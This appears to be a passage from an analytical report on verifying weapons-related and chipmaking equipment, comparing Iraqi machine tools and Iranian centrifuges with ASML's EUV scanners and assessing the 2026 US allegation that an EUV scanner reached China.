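By November 2026, Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites. In February, the International Atomic Energy Agency couldn't give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, the Associated Press reported. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that satellite images showed regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites, but inspectors didn't know what it was. The next day a new war began, and attacks hit nuclear facilities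 again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The IAEA is also worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran did store undeclared centrifuges, it could have installed them there.

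*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatened further attacks. The IAEA was ready to return at short notice. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". By then, the gap in the centrifuge production record was more than five years old.

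### How scanners compare

The sizes and restart times for machine tools and centrifuges in this table are rough estimates. The scanner figures come from the earlier estimates.

| | Iraq's machine tools | Iran's centrifuges | EUV scanners | Immersion DUV scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | mostly one truckload or less | a few people can carry one | 20 or more truckloads | a handful of truckloads |
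| Number | 340 for missile hardware alone | over 20,000 installed, others unknown | hundreds worldwide | several times as many |
| Time to restart after a move | days to weeks | weeks for a cascade | at least 15 weeks | at least 5 weeks |
| Dependence on one foreign maker | low | none | very high | moderate |
| Complete starting inventory | yes, for tagged machines | only for installed machines | feasible from ASML's records | harder because of second-hand sales |

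On most of these points, EUV scanners are the easiest equipment to track. A state without a working design of its own can't secretly build more of them during a gap in monitoring, and the maker's delivery records are in another country. Inspectors would therefore know how many scanners to look for after the gap, just as inspectors in Iraq in 2002 knew how much equipment to look for. They would lose this advantage if the state learned to build its own scanners, which could happen sooner with immersion machines.

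The satellite work in Iraq is a less hopeful precedent. It depended on seeing wrecked or missing buildings, but removing a scanner would leave the fab standing. The satellites also failed to show where the machines went. Fewer buildings can house an EUV scanner than a lathe, but inspectors still have to get inside them, and they have not managed to do that at Isfahan.

Inspectors used serial numbers to identify an engine in a Dutch scrapyard as one they had tagged in Iraq. The serial numbers on a scanner's main modules would likewise identify it if it turned up abroad. UNMOVIC also benefited from having an inventory that was only a few months old when the removals began. Scanner inspectors who expect to lose access should update their inventory while they still can.

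In 1991 Iraq described its Al Hakam plant as a civilian facility for products such as vaccines. Inspectors found it suspicious, but assumed that its safety barriers were too poor for growing dangerous germs. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents there. Inspectors looking for a relocated scanner could make a similar mistake if they ruled out a building because its floor or air would not meet a chipmaker's standards.

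Chips are harder to monitor than scanners because, like Iran's rotors, they are small and the state makes them domestically. The 35,000 wafers that one hidden EUV scanner might print during a year-long gap in monitoring would weigh about 4.5 tonnes, and one truck could probably carry them away.

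## The 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner in China

In 2026 governments argued over a possibly missing EUV scanner. They had no treaty on scanners and no inspectors to send. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019, under American pressure, so even one machine there would be a serious breach of export controls. The machine would also have crossed a border, which should make its move easier to investigate than one between two buildings in the same country.

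### What American officials alleged

*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. Bloomberg made the meetings public on 18 June 2026, citing people familiar with them.

Senior officials also told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications ASML was not acting in good faith, because it had exported EUV-related equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, this included specialised systems for transporting EUV machines. ASML denies the allegation. The officials declined to show their evidence because of its sensitivity, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof that a scanner was in China.

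Either allegation could be true without the other. A set of transport gear arriving in China could still be an early sign of a relocation. But ASML also sells immersion scanners to China, and those need transport gear too, so an investigator would have to know whether the equipment fits only EUV modules.

The officials may have had evidence even though they said nothing about it. Releasing a photograph from inside a Chinese fab, for example, could expose whoever took it. In the Toshiba case, the US government probably learned of the illegal sales from an insider, whose account was correct.

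Gore-Langton notes that the United States had aired suspicions about EUV scanners in China before without producing evidence, and that it was unclear why the issue had come back. Washington was already trying to tighten controls on ASML before the report appeared. According to Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, a US law proposed in April would make allies follow American export controls. On 20 April John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China Committee, wrote to the secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). A missing EUV scanner would strengthen the case for tighter controls, so it is reasonable to want evidence, though this doesn't suggest that anyone invented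 the story.

The officials could also have made an honest mistake. An informant might have seen EUV light in the Shenzhen laboratory where former ASML engineers built a prototype and assumed it came from a Dutch scanner. No public evidence shows that this happened.

### ASML's denial and its inventory

ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China". It also denied shipping any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Read strictly, the second denial might not cover a transport frame, which crews use with a scanner rather than in one. ASML may well have meant to include transport frames, but naming them would have made the denial more useful.

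ASML had also circulated an internal presentation titled *No indication of any ASML EUV System in China*. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the presentation lists 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none of the 340 in China. ASML says it knows where every EUV scanner it has built is. Tom's Hardware adds that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has bought only one, which is still in the Netherlands.

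ASML also points out that an EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. It argues that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company knowing. According to the presentation, ASML can also detect when a scanner loses its data connection, and customers can't relocate one without the company's help.

Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some people in the industry found the difficulty so obvious that they ridiculed the allegation. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had already complained to Bloomberg about repeated "negative rumors", according to Wccftech's *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government*.

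The ridicule goes too far, because a scanner travels in pieces and would not have to be smuggled as a single object the size of a school bus. The Soviet Union also received four milling machines that were each heavier than an EUV scanner. The servicing argument is stronger, but it applies only to a scanner that prints chips month after month. A laboratory that wanted to take one apart and copy it would need neither spare parts nor requalification. The Shenzhen team had struggled most with its optics, so even a broken scanner with intact mirrors could have been valuable to it.

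### The Dutch government's position

The Dutch foreign ministry first responded in general terms. It told Reuters that controlled equipment, parts and technology need an export licence, that it enforces the rules very strictly and that it "steps in where necessary".

On 23 June, Hoogeveen, a member of parliament from the right-wing party JA21, asked whether the government had known about the accusation beforehand, whether the United States had shared concrete evidence, and whether there was any reason to think the accusation could be well founded (*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de minister van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026).

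The foreign ministry's civil servants had a draft reply ready by 3 July. In the short accompanying note, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), they described Bloomberg's article as passing on "geruchten" (rumours). This suggests how the ministry regarded the story, but the note contains no findings of its own.

The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, sent the formal reply a week later, giving a single answer to all three questions (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He wrote that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, and that at that moment they had none. He would not say publicly whether the United States had shared any information, and he declined to assess ASML's statement. He agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export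 controls.

Sjoerdsma's answer gives ASML limited support because it does not say that anyone had investigated and found every scanner in place. The government could have written the same answer whether it had checked thoroughly or simply received no evidence. The Netherlands also has an interest in the outcome, since ASML is its most valuable listed company.

*Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that on 23 June, the day Hoogeveen sent his questions, Sjoerdsma was in Washington signing the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. He was also lobbying against the bill in talks with the Americans, and *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes him as mainly irritated afterwards.

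Between July and early December, neither government seems to have published anything new about the scanner. The dispute shifted to the bill, by then known as the MATCH Act, and so mostly concerned DUV machines. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported the same day that an important vote in Congress was approaching. A week later, the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead that Washington wants to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

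### What each claim rests on

ASML's arguments sound like one case, but outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Claim | What it rests on | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could move a scanner unnoticed | physical difficulty | nobody directly; past moves are the best guide |
| Customers can't relocate one without ASML | physical difficulty, plus tools and software that ASML controls | experienced installation engineers |
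| 314 scanners are operating, none in China | ASML's records | the fabs' owners and their governments |
| 26 are retired, none in China | ASML's records | whoever has the machines or their parts |
| ASML would notice a lost connection | ASML's data logs | an auditor with access to the logs |
| SMIC's scanner is still in the Netherlands | ASML's records | Dutch officials, in one visit |
| ASML exported EUV transport gear | undisclosed American evidence | Dutch customs and licensing officials |
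| An EUV scanner is in China | undisclosed American evidence | inspectors, if they knew the site and China let them in |

The data logs would be more useful than the general statement that ASML can detect interruptions. At the invented rate used earlier, one innocent outage of 11 weeks or more per hundred scanner-years, 314 scanners would have about three such outages a year. ASML could list them and give the reason for each, and someone outside the company could visit those few machines. A scanner moved to China permanently would presumably still be sending no data, so the list could be narrowed to scanners whose outages haven't ended.

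But the logs don't cover scanners that weren't connected, which probably include the 26 retired machines and any new ones on their way to a customer. IO+'s *ASML beats forecasts, lifts outlook as AI demand surges* puts ASML's capacity for standard EUV scanners at about 65 in 2026. If ASML ships that many in a year and each takes 15 weeks from arrival to first exposure, about 19 are being installed at any time (65 × 15 ÷ 52). It isn't clear whether the figure of 314 includes them. SMIC's scanner is equally hard to classify, since it may be neither operating nor retired.

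### The 26 retired scanners

If a complete EUV scanner did reach China, it seems most likely to have been a retired one. Taking a working scanner would reduce a fab's output, break the scanner's data connection, and deprive the owner of a machine worth more than $200 million. A retired scanner prints nothing, and few people have a reason to look at it. Some of the 26 are presumably early development machines, too slow for a commercial fab but still useful to engineers studying how ASML built one.

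To account for the 26 machines, an investigator would need to know each one's serial number and last site, when it stopped working, and who has it now.

If the scanner is in storage, an investigator can open the crates and compare the serial numbers on the main modules with ASML's records. If engineers took it apart for spares, its stages or mirrors may now be inside other scanners, and the investigator would have to use service records to find those machines.

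A scrapped scanner is the hardest to verify because there may be nothing left to inspect. Dated photographs of the destruction and the scrap dealer's receipts would help. If a machine weighed 180 tonnes and the receipts cover only 60, the owner should be able to explain the difference. The optics matter most here too, and without evidence of what happened to them, the scanner should be treated as unaccounted for.

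Under an inspection agreement, inspectors could reasonably end their inquiry into a retired scanner once ASML confirmed that it had taken the machine back. ASML's confirmation could not settle this dispute because the American officials were questioning the company's good faith.

### Why ASML's list could not end the dispute

A maker's inventory is good evidence for detecting a fab's secret sale of a scanner, since ASML would probably notice that the fab had stopped requesting service for the machine and would have every reason to report it. The inventory is much weaker evidence if the maker's own employees helped to divert the scanner, because they could also have falsified its entry.

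Invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 similar allegations there is no scanner in China, in five a customer diverted one without ASML's knowledge, and in five ASML employees helped. Suppose also that ASML's records would expose 90 percent of the secret customer diversions but none of those that employees helped with. If the records look clean, the remaining cases are the 990 with no scanner, an average of half a case of secret customer diversion, and the five with employee help. The chance that a scanner is in China falls from 1 percent to about 0.55 percent, and employees helped in ten-elevenths of the remaining diversions.

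ASML's list is still some evidence, because a false one could ruin the company if it came out, and fab owners know how many scanners they have. But the published figures are only worldwide totals, which no single owner can contradict. ASML could have made its case much stronger by sending each owner the serial numbers it had recorded at that owner's sites and publishing the owners' signed confirmations. Anyone hiding a diversion would then have needed the owner's help as well.

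The American evidence has a similar weakness, since it comes from a government that was pressing for tighter controls. Outsiders also can't examine it. Gore-Langton cites Bloomberg's remark that ASML was left to prove a negative. That is usually impossible, but it may be feasible here because there are few machines and only one company makes them.

### What an independent count would have settled

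Investigators could have tested the main allegation without entering China. If ASML is right, all 340 scanners are outside China, mostly in places that cooperate with the United States, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Ireland. Authorities there could have sent teams to read the serial numbers. If one team can check ten scanners a day, as assumed earlier for a single large fab, five teams would need seven working days plus travel. Nobody has announced such a count. Chipmakers would probably object to revealing the number of scanners at each site, but the teams could report only whether the numbers matched.

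If one of the 340 scanners were missing, the teams would have to check 306 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting its absence. They could sensibly start with the 26 retired machines and those still being installed.

The teams would also need to make sure that ASML's list was complete, since they would not notice the absence of a scanner that had never been on it. They could check the list against suppliers' records. TRUMPF makes the drive lasers and Zeiss makes the mirrors, so the two German companies' deliveries, after allowing for spares, should match the number of scanners on the list. Anyone falsifying the list would then have to make it agree with both companies' records.

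If every scanner were accounted for, any EUV machine in China could not be one of them and would most likely be the prototype or a successor to it. If one was missing, investigators could use its serial number to find its last owner and the date of its last service. That would not prove the scanner was in China, but Lutnick would have had a specific machine to ask about.

Dutch officials could investigate the allegation about exported equipment by comparing ASML's shipments to China with its export licences and opening a few crates. A count could not settle it, because nobody can check where every component is. Tom's Hardware says an EUV scanner has 100,000 components, so 340 scanners contain about 34 million. To investigate the transport gear, the Dutch would need the American officials to say at least what kind of equipment they meant.

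The count would also go out of date quickly. At 65 scanners a year, about 30 more could have left ASML's factory between Bloomberg's report in June and early December. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring the total for those two years to 195 scanners. Whoever kept the count would have to record each new scanner as it left the factory and follow it until it printed its first wafer.
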